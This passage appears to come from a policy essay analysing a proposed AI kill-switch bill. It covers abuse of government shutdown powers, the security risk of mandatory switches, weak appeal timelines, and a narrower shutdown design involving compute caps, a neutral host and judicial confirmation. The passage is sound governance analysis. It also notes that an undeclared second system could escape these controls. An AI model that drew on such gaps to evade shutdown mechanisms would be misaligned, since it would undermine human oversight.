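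We cannot tell from this episode whether the motive was security or spite, and that is a fair part of the problem. A government with this power could switch off the AI that an opposition party, a newspaper or a court relied on, and call it a safety measure. In an exit bargain, it could also switch off the faction's retained system the evening before it made the arrests. In the example, the government could then reduce *r* to zero whenever it liked, so the faction would treat a general shutdown power as a promise already broken.

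The faction might also abuse the power. Its allies would gain control of the switch if they won a later election, and so would anyone who broke into it. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would make critical infrastructure less secure, and compares them to a 1990s plan for encryption chips that the government could unlock. The argument is stronger in a country whose outgoing rulers built its AI systems, because their engineers would know where the switches were.

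The bill's appeal process would do little against a hurried and unfair order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, while the order stayed in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Only the D.C. Circuit could then review it. Losing its main system for five days might not matter much to a large company, but it would matter a good deal to a party or newspaper a week before an election. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

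A narrower power would be better for an exit bargain. The agreement could state how much compute the faction may run, and let the neutral host cut anything above that amount without asking either side. The government could ask for a complete shutdown, but the system would come back on unless a judge confirmed the shutdown within a day or two. The bill already requires companies to preserve the weights after an order, which would help reverse a mistake. In the example, the host would keep the declared force below 60, and the judge would stop the government from taking it below 20 on a pretext. Neither could do anything about a second system the faction never declared.
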